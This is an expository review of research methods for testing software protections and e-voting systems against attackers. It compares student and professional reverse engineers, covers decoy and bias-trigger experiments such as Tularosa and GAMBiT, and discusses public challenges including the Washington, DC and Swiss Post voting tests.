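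Hänsch and colleagues compared people with more and less programming experience, which mostly involves readable code with sensible names. Few if any of the participants had the different kind of experience that comes from years of removing obfuscation, and only 24 per cent had taken a course on obfuscation. The results therefore also don't show that expertise hardly matters once code is obfuscated.

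Other results also suggest that general programming experience is not what attackers need most. In Nguyen and colleagues' test of code comprehension, experience in a language mainly helped people understand obfuscated code in that language. Participants in the car-game experiments answered questions about readable code more efficiently in their second session than in their first, but improved very little on obfuscated code. In the space-game experiment, students' scores on 33 questions about C did not significantly predict whether they succeeded. The result came closest to significance for the version with eight small pieces on the server, where better programmers seemed to do better (p = 0.044), but Viticchié and colleagues had set a stricter threshold of 0.017 because they were running three tests.

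A designer who wants to know how skill affects the results should test participants on the skills the attack requires. Years of programming and course grades may help make groups comparable, but they are poor measures of how closely someone resembles a professional attacker.

The fastest students are not a dependable substitute for experts either. Ceccato and colleagues compared the shortest time for each task on readable and obfuscated code. Sometimes the obfuscated code took much longer. The fastest PhD student to create the shortcut in the car game on readable code took 1 minute, while the fastest on renamed code took 10. But for three of the eight tasks, the fastest PhD student on renamed code beat the fastest on readable code, once with a recorded time of 0 minutes. With about 11 students in each group, the fastest time depends too much on who happened to be in the group.

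### Comparisons between students and professionals

The obvious test would be to have students and professional reverse engineers attack the same software with and without a protection. Nobody seems to have done this properly. Four of the 13 student experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed also included more experienced reverse engineers, but only one of the four used protected software other than malware. Its report contains only speculation about how the professionals differed from the students.

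Of the four, Yakdan and colleagues (2016) provide the clearest comparison. To compare decompilers, they gave malware samples to 21 students who had completed intensive training in malware analysis and to 9 professionals. The participants were at least doing a reverse engineer's work, though on samples of only 12 to 69 lines of code. Overall, the professionals did better, which is unsurprising and doesn't show whether a protection would slow both groups by the same factor. The groups also had different incentives. Students received €40, while professionals received early access to the results and the new decompiler, because the researchers thought a small payment would not motivate them.

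Studies of other security work have found smaller differences. Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, asked three groups to judge how severe software weaknesses were:

- 35 computer science students without security training
- 19 students with three or four years of security training
- 19 security professionals, typically with six years of experience

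Each participant had 90 minutes to rate 30 weaknesses from short written descriptions. They used a standard scoring system with criteria such as whether someone can attack remotely and whether the attack requires a user to do something. The researchers measured accuracy against the official ratings. Participants with security knowledge were more accurate than those without it, but the professionals had no clear advantage over the trained students.

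The participants were assessors, not attackers. None of them had used this version of the scoring system before, so the professionals could not rely on routine. Allodi and colleagues cite research in other fields in which experts did little better than novices when a problem was new and their usual rules did not help. Expert attackers can often rely on routine, because much of their expertise is recognising a familiar protection and reusing an old method. The result is therefore more relevant to a protection that nobody has seen before, though even then professionals would know the tools better.

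The same paper cites a study in which participants searched code for weaknesses, a task closer to attacking. Security professionals did not do better than students, and those with more years of security experience found fewer weaknesses. Finding a weakness is often the first step of an attack, but someone reading source code for mistakes does not face a protection designed to stop them.

Research on developers has also produced mixed results. Allodi and colleagues describe three experiments. In one, with programmers recruited through GitHub, a website where developers share code, only years of programming experience significantly predicted how well people did simple security tasks. In another, on encryption tools, people with security skills wrote more secure programs, though not as secure as they believed. In the third, professionals and students differed noticeably when they developed Android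 apps.

*Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments* (Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello, 2025) compared 62 undergraduates with 42 professional developers from two multinational companies. Both groups fixed bugs in the same 1,400-line version of the game Pac-Man. On average, the students fixed 55 per cent of their bugs and the professionals fixed 28 per cent.

This exaggerates the difference, because the students had four bugs to fix in 40 minutes and the professionals had six in 45. The averages correspond to about 2.2 bugs per student and 1.7 per professional, or 3.3 and 2.3 per hour. The students were still significantly faster, but they had completed two training sessions and were in their fifth experimental session, while the professionals were in their first. The researchers also interrupted the professionals three times with messages imitating a customer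 or manager asking about progress. Professionals at one of the three offices did about as well as the students. That office's professionals had fewer years in the job than those at the other two, and more of them had a master's degree.

Romano and colleagues suggest that a realistic setting may matter more than whether the participants are professionals. Their data cannot establish this, since the setting, the training and the people all differed at once. But it is a useful warning against comparing professionals at work with students in a quiet laboratory. If interruptions had slowed the professionals in an attack experiment, researchers might have wrongly concluded that students were a cautious choice of stand-in.

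The studies by Romano and colleagues and by Allodi and colleagues compared only how good the two groups were at the same task, not the effect of a defence on each group.

In the 1990s, Porter and colleagues compared methods for finding faults in written software requirements, first with students and then with professionals. Zhang and colleagues cite these experiments to support the view that a treatment can have the same effect on both groups even if students do worse overall. Inspecting a document is very different from attacking a protected program, but repeating the student experiment with professionals and comparing the treatment's effects as well as the scores is the right design.

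### The dispute in software engineering

Software-engineering researchers have argued for decades about whether students can represent professional developers. Romano and colleagues summarise several comparisons that support using students. In 2000, Höst and colleagues asked graduate students and project managers how ten factors affect the time a project takes, and found only minor differences. In 2015, Salman and colleagues found that graduate students and professionals wrote code of similar quality when both used a method that was new to them.

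Falessi and colleagues (2018) collected the opinions of 65 researchers who run such experiments and then asked 27 to rate 14 statements based on those opinions. They concluded that using students is an acceptable simplification in laboratory experiments, as long as researchers consider which part of the developer population the students represent. A final-year student might be a good model of someone in their first job but a poor one of a senior engineer. They also thought that the existing comparisons did not settle the question and that the answer probably depends on context.

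In four commentaries published the same year, other researchers disagreed about how much realism an experiment needs. Per Runeson argued that realism matters less in laboratory studies, which examine a small part of a larger process. He thought the use of students should be only one factor in judging a study's quality. Martin Shepperd wanted researchers to consider the participants, task and setting together, because they affect one another. For example, a student may be a reasonable substitute for a professional on a short, isolated task but a bad one on a project lasting several weeks.

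Dag Sjøberg and Gunnar Bergersen were the most critical. They thought researchers with a well-designed experiment and enough money could find motivated professionals, and they warned against using a few favourable comparisons to justify using students in general. But they did not think professionals were always better, because differences within each group can matter as much as differences between the groups, and a handful of professionals may not represent their profession. They recommended measuring skill directly, since years of experience are not the same as ability.

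Dror Feitelson (2022) accepts students as participants if they are near the end of their degree and have the skills the task requires, but argues that researchers should never use them to represent experts. This restriction is mild for much of software engineering, because many professional developers are not experts and companies hire new graduates to do ordinary development work.

Feitelson's rule is much stricter for software protection. If a company mainly fears the specialists who are often the first to break a commercial product, the rule excludes students as their stand-ins. It would still allow students if the company wanted to deter ordinary customers from trying to cheat, because most of those customers probably know less about programming than a master's student in computer science.

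Zhang and colleagues think most of the arguments from software engineering also apply to reverse engineering, but they reject the claim that senior students resemble young professionals. That claim works for software development because programming is the main subject of the students' degree, and many have done internships or large projects. But most computer science graduates have had little training in reverse engineering, a speciality that also includes steps developers rarely need, such as running an unknown program to form a first impression of it and comparing fragments of code with known implementations.

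It is also difficult to tell what students have learned about reverse engineering. A description such as "final-year master's students in software engineering" gives readers a fairly good idea of the students' programming skills, because degrees in that subject have much in common. Reverse engineering has no comparable standard. Under one widely used set of guidelines for cybersecurity degrees, students should be able to "List reasons why someone would reverse engineer a component", which they could do without ever having used a disassembler. In the reviewed experiments, researchers usually described the relevant training in only a few words, so Zhang and colleagues found it almost impossible to judge how far the results apply to professionals.

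Zhang and colleagues also doubt that students' enthusiasm makes up for any of this. In ordinary software engineering, a student may care more about an experiment than a developer sent by their employer. Breaking a protection is more like a competition, and professionals who agree to take part may be just as keen to win. Zhang and colleagues admit that they have no hard evidence for this, but they have long taught students to reverse engineer, and say that even lightly protected programs are hard enough for many of them.

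Students could be better stand-ins for professionals in reverse engineering experiments when the protection being tested is new. Salman and colleagues found students and professionals most alike when the method was new to both, as a truly new protection would be. But this would help only briefly, until experts learn to recognise the protection, and a company that sells the same product for years needs to know what happens afterwards.

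A company whose choice depends on how specialists would respond has to find some specialists and pay them for their time.

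## Hiring professional attackers

The fullest published account of specialists attacking protected software comes from Aspire, a research project funded by the European Union. The project built tools that apply many protections to the same program, and three digital-security companies in it each had professionals attack one of their own Android applications. Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues, in *Understanding the Behaviour of Hackers while Performing Attack Tasks*, describe the targets, whose size here excludes the protection code:

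| Company | Application | Lines of code | Types of protection | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagravision | Media player | 6,487 | 5 | Get around the copy protection |
| SafeNet | Licence manager | 58,283 | 6 | Forge a valid licence key |
| Gemalto | One-time password system | 338,103 | 3 | Generate valid passwords without credentials |

Each company's security experts chose the combination of protections they thought would work best for their product. The options included white-box cryptography, which is meant to hide an encryption key even from someone who can watch the program run, and remote attestation, in which a server checks that nobody has altered the program. This layered protection is much closer to what a pirate faces than the students' car game was.

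The attackers came from firms that the three companies regularly pay to test their products, and the companies added some of their own security analysts. Each team worked full time for 30 days and then handed in a written report. The researchers gave the teams a report template with questions about what they did, how much expertise each step took, what got in their way, when they changed plans and how much money would justify the effort.

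Seven researchers separately marked the passages that showed how the attackers worked and labelled them in their own words, though not all seven covered every report. They made 459 annotations, but there were fewer separate observations because several researchers could annotate the same sentence. Of the annotations, 279 were on the media player, because the team that attacked it had written the most. The researchers then agreed on a common set of labels over two conference calls.

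Ceccato and colleagues do not disclose which of the three applications the teams broke, so readers cannot use the experiment even to show that a particular one can be broken. They can still learn from it how professionals go about an attack.

### How the Aspire teams worked

The teams made guesses about the protections and tested them. For example, the team attacking the media player could not attach a debugger because another process was already attached to the program, as a debugger would be. They guessed that the protection used this process to block other debuggers, and studied a similar protection on a simpler application. They also got ideas from failures. When a copy of the program's memory turned out to be incomplete, they began to doubt their tool and changed their approach.

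The professionals preferred existing tools, adapted them if necessary and built new ones mainly when no existing tool would work. Those attacking the licence manager wrote their own loader so that they could run one of its libraries outside the application. Those attacking the password system used a modified operating-system kernel to bypass the anti-debugging protection. Some obstacles were unrelated to protection, such as Android's limits on network access and file size.

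The teams also kept estimating how much work each route would take, and they usually thought that removing a protection completely would take a lot of work. A protection can therefore change an attacker's route even if nobody breaks it. For example, the password system decrypted some of its code shortly before running it, so its attackers could intercept the decrypted code without breaking the encryption.

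Ceccato and colleagues conclude that the effort attackers expect matters more than a protection's theoretical strength, and that companies should use weak protections such as renaming if these discourage the faster attacks. The reports make this plausible, but they contain no measurements of how long any protection delayed an attacker. The researchers who interpreted the reports also worked for the project that developed the protections.

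Three teams can show that professionals do certain things, but not how common those things are. Some evidence suggests that the findings apply more widely. *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks* (2017) based its models of attackers' behaviour on the professionals' reports alone, and the models needed only small additions when the same researchers later applied them to an amateur who had won a public challenge.

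### What the researchers gave up for access

The security firms wanted minimal intrusion into their work. They ruled out video recording and screen capture, and would provide information only in a final report. The researchers could not publish how many people were in each team. To protect confidentiality, each team attacked only its own company's program, and only the project's academic partners could read all three reports. The researchers also removed sensitive details from the published quotations, leaving gaps. None of the teams reported how they divided their time between activities, although the template included a question about this.

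Even with better records, the experiment could not have measured the effect of the protections, because no team attacked an unprotected version and each program had several protections. If the team attacking the licence manager had needed 20 days, we would not know whether the unprotected program would have taken them 2 days or 15, or which of the six types of protection had caused the delay. Comparing the teams would not help either, because they had different members, targets and tasks.

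The reports are better evidence about behaviour, but attackers write them afterwards for a client, so they may forget or leave out dead ends and describe their decisions as more orderly than they were.

### The Tularosa study

Professionals sometimes accept much closer observation. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment by the US Department of Defense and Sandia National Laboratories with more than 130 professional red-teamers, who imitate attackers to test an organisation's defences. They let the researchers record their keystrokes, screens and network traffic. Most also completed personality and reasoning tests and wore wristbands that measured their heart rate.

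The researchers tested whether decoy computers slow down an attacker who is already inside a company's network. Each participant attacked their own copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For some participants, the researchers added 50 decoys, which looked like real machines in a scan but which nobody could break into. On the first day, they also warned some participants with decoys and some without that there might be deception on the network, which made four groups. On the second day, everyone attacked a new version of the network without a warning. The researchers removed the decoys for those who had faced them and added decoys for the group that had started with neither decoys nor a warning.

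Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, give the main results. Of 139 participants, they excluded 16, mostly because of problems with data collection or a late start. Two of their measures were the number of successful break-ins that participants reported, and the number of alerts from attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known exploit for Windows, on real machines:

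| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Average successes reported | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Average EternalBlue alerts | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |

Decoys also drew attackers' effort away from real machines. Among participants with decoys, at least 52 per cent of the commands that included a machine's address targeted a decoy, and every participant set off a decoy's alarm before reporting that they had broken into a real machine. Only one person correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

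The warning alone had no statistically significant effect, though some participants blamed decoys that did not exist. One reported, "This network was filled with deception," and described spending most of the day on false leads.

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues conclude that decoys work, and that they may work even better if attackers know about them. Several different measures support the first conclusion, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Warned participants set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes instead of 21, and only half as many tried to log in to a decoy. The researchers interpret this as slower progress, but it could also mean that the warning made people more careful around decoys. The dissertation *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* also supports the second conclusion, but it analyses the same participants' network traffic, so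 it is not an independent replication.

The statistics also have problems. The researchers tested many outcomes and left out the non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so readers cannot tell how many of the reported differences might be due to chance. One comparison has a printed p-value of 0.0034, but the test statistic given with it corresponds to a p-value of at least 0.034. The researchers also usually assigned everyone in a session to the same group, so anything unusual about one of the 17 sessions could affect one group more than the others.

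Still, unlike the Aspire experiment, this one can support a comparative claim, because it had a comparison group, identical networks and the same amount of time for each participant. These controls made the experiment less realistic. Participants worked alone, though most were used to groups of two or three, and they had one day for each network, though more than half said their normal jobs lasted at least a week. The networks had no real users, and participants faced no consequences if the defenders noticed them.

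The Tularosa researchers could collect so much partly because they owned the target. They had no commercial product to keep secret, and the nondisclosure agreement bound only the participants. The participants also knew before they travelled that the researchers would monitor them and their employers would not learn how well they did.

### Screening and session length in GAMBiT

The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, later funded a programme called ReSCIND to use attackers' psychological weaknesses against them. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) says the programme grew out of the complaint that earlier research had focused on attackers' skills and neglected their state of mind. GAMBiT, with its two-day attacks on a simulated company network, is one of ReSCIND's projects.

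Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, placed "triggers" in the network that were meant to exploit particular biases. One was a group of accounts with names ending in "-adm", which seemed to have administrator rights but did not. It targeted base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge by a striking detail and ignore how common something is. Another was a note containing a password that might give quick access, next to a description of a slower but more reliable attack.

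The project is particularly useful for its record of how many people a researcher has to approach to find enough skilled attackers. Applicants first completed a questionnaire, and those who passed it could take a cybersecurity skills test:

| | First round | Second and third rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed interest | 96 | 238 |
| Passed the questionnaire | 56 | 147 |
| Took the skills test | 45 | 103 |
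| Passed the skills test | 27 | 73 |
| Scheduled to take part | 25 | 64 |
| Finished both days | 19 | 42 |

Fewer than one in five of those who expressed interest finished. The questionnaire had already filtered out less suitable applicants, yet about a third of those who took the skills test failed it. That share depends on where researchers set the pass mark, but a study that relied on the questionnaire alone would have admitted everyone who failed the test.

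Participants who faced triggers got less far into the network (p = 0.0495) and aimed a smaller share of their commands at machines on the route to the most valuable data (p = 0.003). They also set off more intrusion alerts. The first result only just reaches the usual threshold for significance, and all three come from comparing groups that took part at different times. The first group faced triggers in summer 2024, the control group took part from November, and a third group faced triggers in February and March 2025. According to *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*, the third round also used an expanded set of intrusion detection rules, which alone could have increased the number of alerts.

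It is even less certain that the triggers worked by exploiting biases. A false password can waste even a rational attacker's time, because trying it takes little effort and real networks do contain forgotten passwords. Beltz and colleagues point out that targeting accounts with "admin" in their names is also rational. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a third group that faced equally distracting material unrelated to any bias.

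The first round also showed that skilled people who are free to choose their own route may never encounter the treatment. Of 19 participants, 18 came across a password-protected decoy file, but only 10 found files with tempting names. The researchers moved several triggers to busier parts of the network for the later round.

The GAMBiT researchers describe another ReSCIND dataset, in which 111 cybersecurity experts did classic psychological tasks adapted to security problems. The experts showed 81 per cent of the biases known from earlier research. This is evidence that experts have these biases, but not that a defender can stop an attack by exploiting them.

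### How hired attackers differ from criminals

In *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed 12 security professionals, mostly from Central Europe, who had an average of nine years' experience. They interviewed only people who attack with permission, arguing that what criminal groups do is largely a subset of what red teams do. To support this, they cite an analysis of the attack manuals of Conti, a ransomware group, and a report on one of its attacks. This is a good reason to expect criminals and professionals to use similar techniques, but they may use them differently if their goals and risks differ.

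Professional testers differ from real attackers first in how much time they have. A typical penetration test takes one or two people 5 to 10 days. Red-teaming, in which the attackers have a specific mission and try to stay unnoticed, takes three or four people at least 30 days. A tester who has a week to examine an internal network looks for known weaknesses and configuration mistakes and won't spend days searching for a new flaw in Windows, though a criminal group can if the target is valuable enough.

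Clients also save testers time. They may provide an account or a computer inside the network, assuming that a real attacker would eventually get in. They may also switch off firewalls and antivirus software, which one interviewee defended by saying that evading antivirus software "takes time not skill". Such help makes sense if the client wants a list of weaknesses, but in an attack experiment it would remove the delay that the researchers want to measure.

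Testers must also stay within an agreed scope. GAMBiT participants, for example, were not allowed to touch certain parts of the network. Criminals, by contrast, can attack a supplier or bribe an employee. Red teams have the most freedom of any testers because they may deceive employees, but they still avoid fully automated deception, partly for ethical reasons.

Clients expect a report on as many weaknesses as possible, so testers often continue after they have succeeded. Two of Happe and Cito's interviewees said they could often get control of a whole network in the first phase of a test. They note this and look for other ways in until their time runs out. A criminal would be more likely to start stealing data. If researchers want to know how long an attack takes, they should record when the attacker first succeeds, not when the assignment ends.

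The interviews contain little about money or the fear of arrest, so the effects of both are largely inferred. A tester on a fixed fee earns the same if the attack fails, whereas a criminal might give up on a target that no longer seems profitable, as mass attackers probably often do. Testers also have no reason to fear the police, which matters especially for decoys because an attacker who risks prison may move more slowly and scan less. A company may therefore take longer to detect a cautious criminal than the alarms in the Tularosa study suggest, though caution would also slow the criminal down.

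Personality might matter too. The Tularosa participants were more agreeable and conscientious than a large sample of internet users, as one would expect of people who accept a supervised contract. Nobody knows how criminals would score on the same tests. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not documented well how red-teamers and criminals differ in behaviour.

Some of these differences make hired attackers look more dangerous than criminals and others make them look less dangerous, so we cannot estimate a criminal's time by multiplying a professional's by some factor. Professionals are most convincing as stand-ins when the question is mainly technical, such as whether a skilled person can get around a protection with the tools available, and less convincing when the defence is meant to frighten attackers or make the attack unprofitable.

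### Screening, pay and data

Job titles are a poor way to choose professionals. Happe and Cito found that their interviewees did not typically do reverse engineering, except for those who test industrial control systems. An experienced penetration tester may therefore have spent ten years on websites and know little about attacking a protected program. A short test would reveal this, using a program different from the one in the experiment but with a similar kind of protection.

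General ability tests would not serve the same purpose. The Tularosa participants did not differ significantly from samples of university students on tests of abstract reasoning and working memory, so these tests do not seem to measure whatever makes red-teamers better at attacking networks.

Researchers should also recruit more people than they need. In GAMBiT, 89 people were scheduled and 61 finished. A 30-day experiment would probably lose more, unless the participants do it as part of their job.

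The small payments that volunteers usually get are not enough to hire a professional for a working week. The Tularosa researchers hired participants through contracts with their employers and offered a $25 gift card only for the optional psychological part, which six people declined. Researchers who want to imitate a criminal's incentives could add a bonus for success, but they have to define success carefully and offer the same bonus in every treatment. Organisers of hacking contests plant files for participants to find, but the Tularosa team decided against this because it feared that the files would change participants' motives and might give away the decoys.

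Before signing a contract, researchers should agree on what data they will receive and what they may publish. The Aspire experience suggests that a template is not enough. At a minimum, the contract should require:

- the number of attackers and their relevant experience
- the hours each person worked
- the time of each success, or of the decision to give up
- permission to publish whether the attack succeeded

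None of this reveals how the product works, so a company that refuses screen recording may still agree to it. If the company does not agree, researchers can apply the same protections to a program of their own.

It is better to collect reports during the work than at the end. GAMBiT participants reported every hour which techniques they had intended to use and which they had used. The Tularosa Study instead asked participants to post a message whenever they found something useful, and 13 per cent never posted.

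Automatic recording is more complete, but it usually requires attackers to work on the researchers' machines. Participants in the Tularosa study therefore could not use their own proprietary tools, although the researchers installed any publicly available tool that participants requested in advance. Participants rated the selection of tools 3.5 out of 5 on average. The restriction could change the result for attackers whose advantage comes from their private tools, so researchers may prefer to let them use their own machines and accept a less detailed record.

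More data also takes more work to analyse. The Tularosa study produced about 1,600 gigabytes, nearly all of it screen video, and the researchers estimated that having experts label everything could take as much work as the experiment itself. They used software to search the recordings for text that indicated an attack or a stolen file. A team with a smaller budget should decide which events it needs to count before it starts recording, and test whether it can find them in a pilot participant's data.

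## Opening the target to the public

The Aspire project also tried a much cheaper way of finding attackers: a public challenge, in which the organisers let anyone attack a target, usually for a prize. Ceccato and colleagues put eight small protected programs online and offered €200 to the first person to break each one, so the prizes could cost at most €1,600.

Each program contained a random key of 64 characters and told users whether the key they had typed in was correct. The key was too long to guess, so participants had to extract it from the program. They could choose between Linux and Android versions. They needed only an email address to register, but to collect a prize they had to reveal their identity and answer questions by email about how they had found the key. The researchers advertised the challenge on Reddit, on Twitter, at the project's partner institutions and at summer schools.

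One person broke five of the eight programs. The interview confirmed that this was an experienced amateur with advanced but publicly available tools. All eight programs had obfuscated code and checks against tampering, and each also had its own main protection:

| Lines of source code | Main protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | White-box cryptography, anti-debugging | Broken first |
| 164 | Tangled order of execution, anti-debugging | Broken second |
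| 94 | Key stored in an encoded form | Broken third |
| 98 | Encoded key, anti-debugging | Broken fourth |
| 126 | Code translated for a made-up processor | Broken fifth |
| 142 | Some code arrives from a server during the run, anti-debugging | Not broken |
| 209 | Server checks for tampering and supplies some code | Not broken |
| 78 | Server checks the key one character at a time | Not broken |

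The three surviving programs all relied on a server, and as the researchers describe them, none of the other five did. Protections with a server may well be stronger, but these results come from one person, who might have lost interest after breaking five programs. One of the survivors also paused for about 11 days after each character it checked. The researchers added this delay so that attackers would have to alter the code, but it could equally have discouraged them from trying.

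### The amateur and the hired teams

Ceccato and colleagues compared the amateur with the professionals who had spent 30 days attacking the companies' products. The professionals wanted automated attacks that would work every time, while the amateur tried many things by hand and kept the effort as low as possible. The amateur also had difficulties caused by a lack of knowledge, and the researchers had to add a new category to their analysis to cover them. Professionals writing a report for a client may be less willing to admit to such gaps.

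When a company updates its product often, an attack pieced together by hand may be useless against the next version, whereas an automated one might need only small changes.

However, the two groups also had different tasks. The professionals' report template included a question about what it would take to use their attack on a large scale, which gave them a reason to automate it. The amateur needed only one correct key per program and would have earned nothing extra for a method that worked on every copy. A professional who wanted the same €200 might also have worked by hand. The products were also at least 30 times as long as the small programs, so we cannot tell how much of the difference was due to the people.

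The researchers interviewed only the winner, so they have no account of what stopped anyone else. They acknowledge that a study of this size has limited general validity. The study does show that a skilled amateur could break five particular combinations of protections, which is useful to a vendor that had assumed only a professional team could.

### Schneier's argument against cracking contests

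Companies more often use a public challenge to advertise that nobody has broken their product. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier thought this was worthless. His first objection in *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998) is that the rules are usually unfair. Organisers decide what attackers get to work with and what counts as a break, whereas a real attacker may know far more and be satisfied with a lesser break.

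His best example is an encryption method called FEAL. In the mid-1980s, its designers published an encrypted text and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original. Nobody won, but cryptographers repeatedly broke FEAL by other means and came to agree that it was badly flawed.

Schneier's second objection is that nobody controls the analysis. Ten people who each spend 100 hours on a contest may not produce 1,000 hours of analysis, because they may all try the same things or may not be competent.

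He also thinks prizes are poor incentives. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate, $10,000 pays for two weeks of a cryptanalyst's time. But somebody else might win, so a person with a one-in-five chance should value the prize at $2,000, or 16 hours of work. At the same rate, an Aspire prize would pay for less than two hours even if winning were certain.

Attackers have motives besides money, as the Aspire winner suggests and Schneier accepts. But Schneier points out that specialists can also gain prestige by publishing an attack on a widely used system, without trusting an unknown company to judge a contest fairly.

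Someone who succeeds may also keep quiet. A mailing-list reply to the essay, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), notes that it can be far more profitable to wait until the product is on sale and then use the attack.

Schneier accepted some contests, and his own company offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its encryption method, Twofish. The company published the whole method and did not define in advance what a winning analysis had to achieve, so finding a partial weakness could win.

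His argument is mostly about what we can infer when nobody wins. The best reply is that an open call can find attackers whom the organisers would not have thought to hire. A company that hires a web-security firm gets experts in web security. If the weakness is in the mathematics, the company needs a different kind of expert and may not know it. Two public tests of internet voting systems provide evidence for both sides.

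### Washington's voting trial

In 2010, the election board of Washington, DC, wanted to let overseas voters return their ballots through a website. It published the source code and invited the public to attack the system during a mock election. Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues at the University of Michigan accepted, and they describe their attack in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (2012).

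The team found a way in after reading the code for a few hours. When a voter uploaded a completed ballot, the server put part of the file's name into a command without checking it. The team could therefore put its own commands in a ballot's file name, and the server would run them. Using single quotation marks instead of double ones in one line of code would have prevented this.

Within 48 hours of the system going live, the team had almost complete control of the election server. They replaced every vote, worked out how nearly all voters had voted, and made the final page play their university's fight song. Officials responded about 36 hours after the team had finished, and only because someone on a mailing list had asked about the song. The officials stopped the test five days early and dropped their plan to accept ballots through the website that November.

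Public testing clearly succeeded here, but its success depended on one team. The server's logs contained only a handful of attacks by other testers, all simple and unsuccessful. In *J. Alex Halderman Testimony to D.C. City Council on Internet Voting Hack* (2010), Halderman, the professor who assembled the team, said that as far as he knew, no other team had been seriously engaged throughout. Without this small team, the board might have reported that the system had withstood a public test, then opened it to real voters three days later.

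Wolchok and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few people took part. The board announced the starting date only three days in advance, and it was unclear how much legal protection testers had.

The trial is weaker evidence that an open call reaches unexpected people. *Hacking Trial Breaks D.C. Internet Voting System* (Schneier, 2010) quotes a news report in which an official says the board had already been working with the Michigan professor. The board could presumably have asked him to attack the system without inviting everyone else.

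### Swiss Post's public intrusion test

Switzerland's test in 2019 was much bigger and better organised. Swiss Post, the national postal service, had developed a voting system meant to make any manipulation of votes detectable. It opened a copy of the system to attack from 25 February to 24 March and set aside 150,000 francs for rewards of 100 to 50,000 francs each. Swiss Post switched off the automatic blocking of suspicious internet addresses, but the set-up was otherwise unchanged.

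Participants who followed the rules were safe from prosecution. They could try to read or change votes, but they were not allowed to attack the cantons (the Swiss states, which run the elections), the printers of the voting papers or Swiss Post's other services. The rules also excluded overloading the system, attacking voters' own devices and tricking people with fake messages. The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains that other measures control these risks better, and that the test did not aim to prove the system unhackable.

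The final report, the Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019), gives unusually detailed figures on participation:

| Stage | Number | Share of registrations |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 3,186 | 100% |
| Logged in to the test platform (people or teams) | 1,090 | 34% |
| Requested voting cards for the mock vote | 822 | 26% |
| Submitted at least one report | 80 | 2.5% |

These 80 people submitted 173 reports. The company that managed the test accepted 16 of them, all about minor departures from good practice, and Swiss Post paid 2,000 francs in total. Nobody got into the system, changed a vote or broke the secrecy of the ballot.

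Meanwhile, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague were reading the source code, which Swiss Post had released on 7 February. After voting ends, the system's servers shuffle and decrypt the votes and produce mathematical proofs that they did so correctly. Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* how a dishonest server could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed the check. This was possible because nobody could verify how the system had generated some of the numbers the proof relied on.

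The researchers published this flaw on 12 March, nearly two weeks before the intrusion test ended without a successful attack. In all, researchers reported three major flaws in the code. One of them also affected an older version that four cantons were already using. Swiss Post withdrew its system from the 19 May vote.

The flaws did not count as results of the test because nobody had found them by attacking the online system. Participants could hardly have used the shuffling flaw, since they had no direct access to the servers that process the votes. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 'minor' vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* quotes a report in which the company that managed the test admitted that this lack of access made it very hard to test for corrupted votes on the server. As with FEAL, the target survived the contest despite a serious flaw that the rules did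 not cover.

The three researchers did not sign Swiss Post's *Electronic Voting Solution Source Code Access Agreement*, and used a leaked copy of the code instead. The agreement required everyone to register, prohibited sharing the code, and banned any action intended to harm the owners' reputation. Anyone who found a flaw also had to wait at least 45 days after the last contact about it before publishing, unless the owners agreed to less.

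Even so, they received part of a reward. According to Open Privacy's *Research into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities impacting the Swiss Post / Scytl e-voting System*, Lewis donated a share of 2,500 francs to the organisation, which was more than everyone in the intrusion test received together.

The Swiss case supports both Schneier's complaint about arbitrary rules and the reply to him. Teague and Pereira had often worked together but did not know Lewis, who had been posting about the code on Twitter, as Teague told The CyberWire, a security news service. An organiser who had hired Teague and Pereira might never have thought of Lewis, or the reverse. The Chancellery thought it very likely that media coverage of the test had led more people to examine the code, and it said the reports on the code were the most useful. The public call seems to have helped, but mainly by drawing attention to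 material that people could study however they liked.

### How to read "nobody broke it"

In the press release *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), Swiss Post said that around 3,200 international IT experts had carried out targeted attacks on its system. That is roughly the number of people who registered, and the Chancellery thought they probably included interested citizens as well as experts.

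Registration takes a few minutes and says little about effort. If we again assume exponential solving times, with an average of r breaks per hour of competent work, the chance that nobody succeeds in H hours is

e^(−rH),

which falls below 5 per cent once rH exceeds 3. If nobody succeeds in H hours, we can therefore be fairly confident that a break takes at least H/3 hours on average.

Nobody knows H for the Swiss test. If all 3,186 people who registered had worked for 16 hours each, H would be about 51,000, and a break would take at least 17,000 hours on average, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. If only the 80 people who submitted reports had worked that long, H would be 1,280 and the minimum would be about 430 hours, which a criminal working full time could do in 11 weeks. The headline would be the same in both cases, and also if people had worked far fewer hours.

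Even an accurate figure for H would cover only the attacks the rules allowed. It would also be too optimistic if many participants had repeated the same standard checks.

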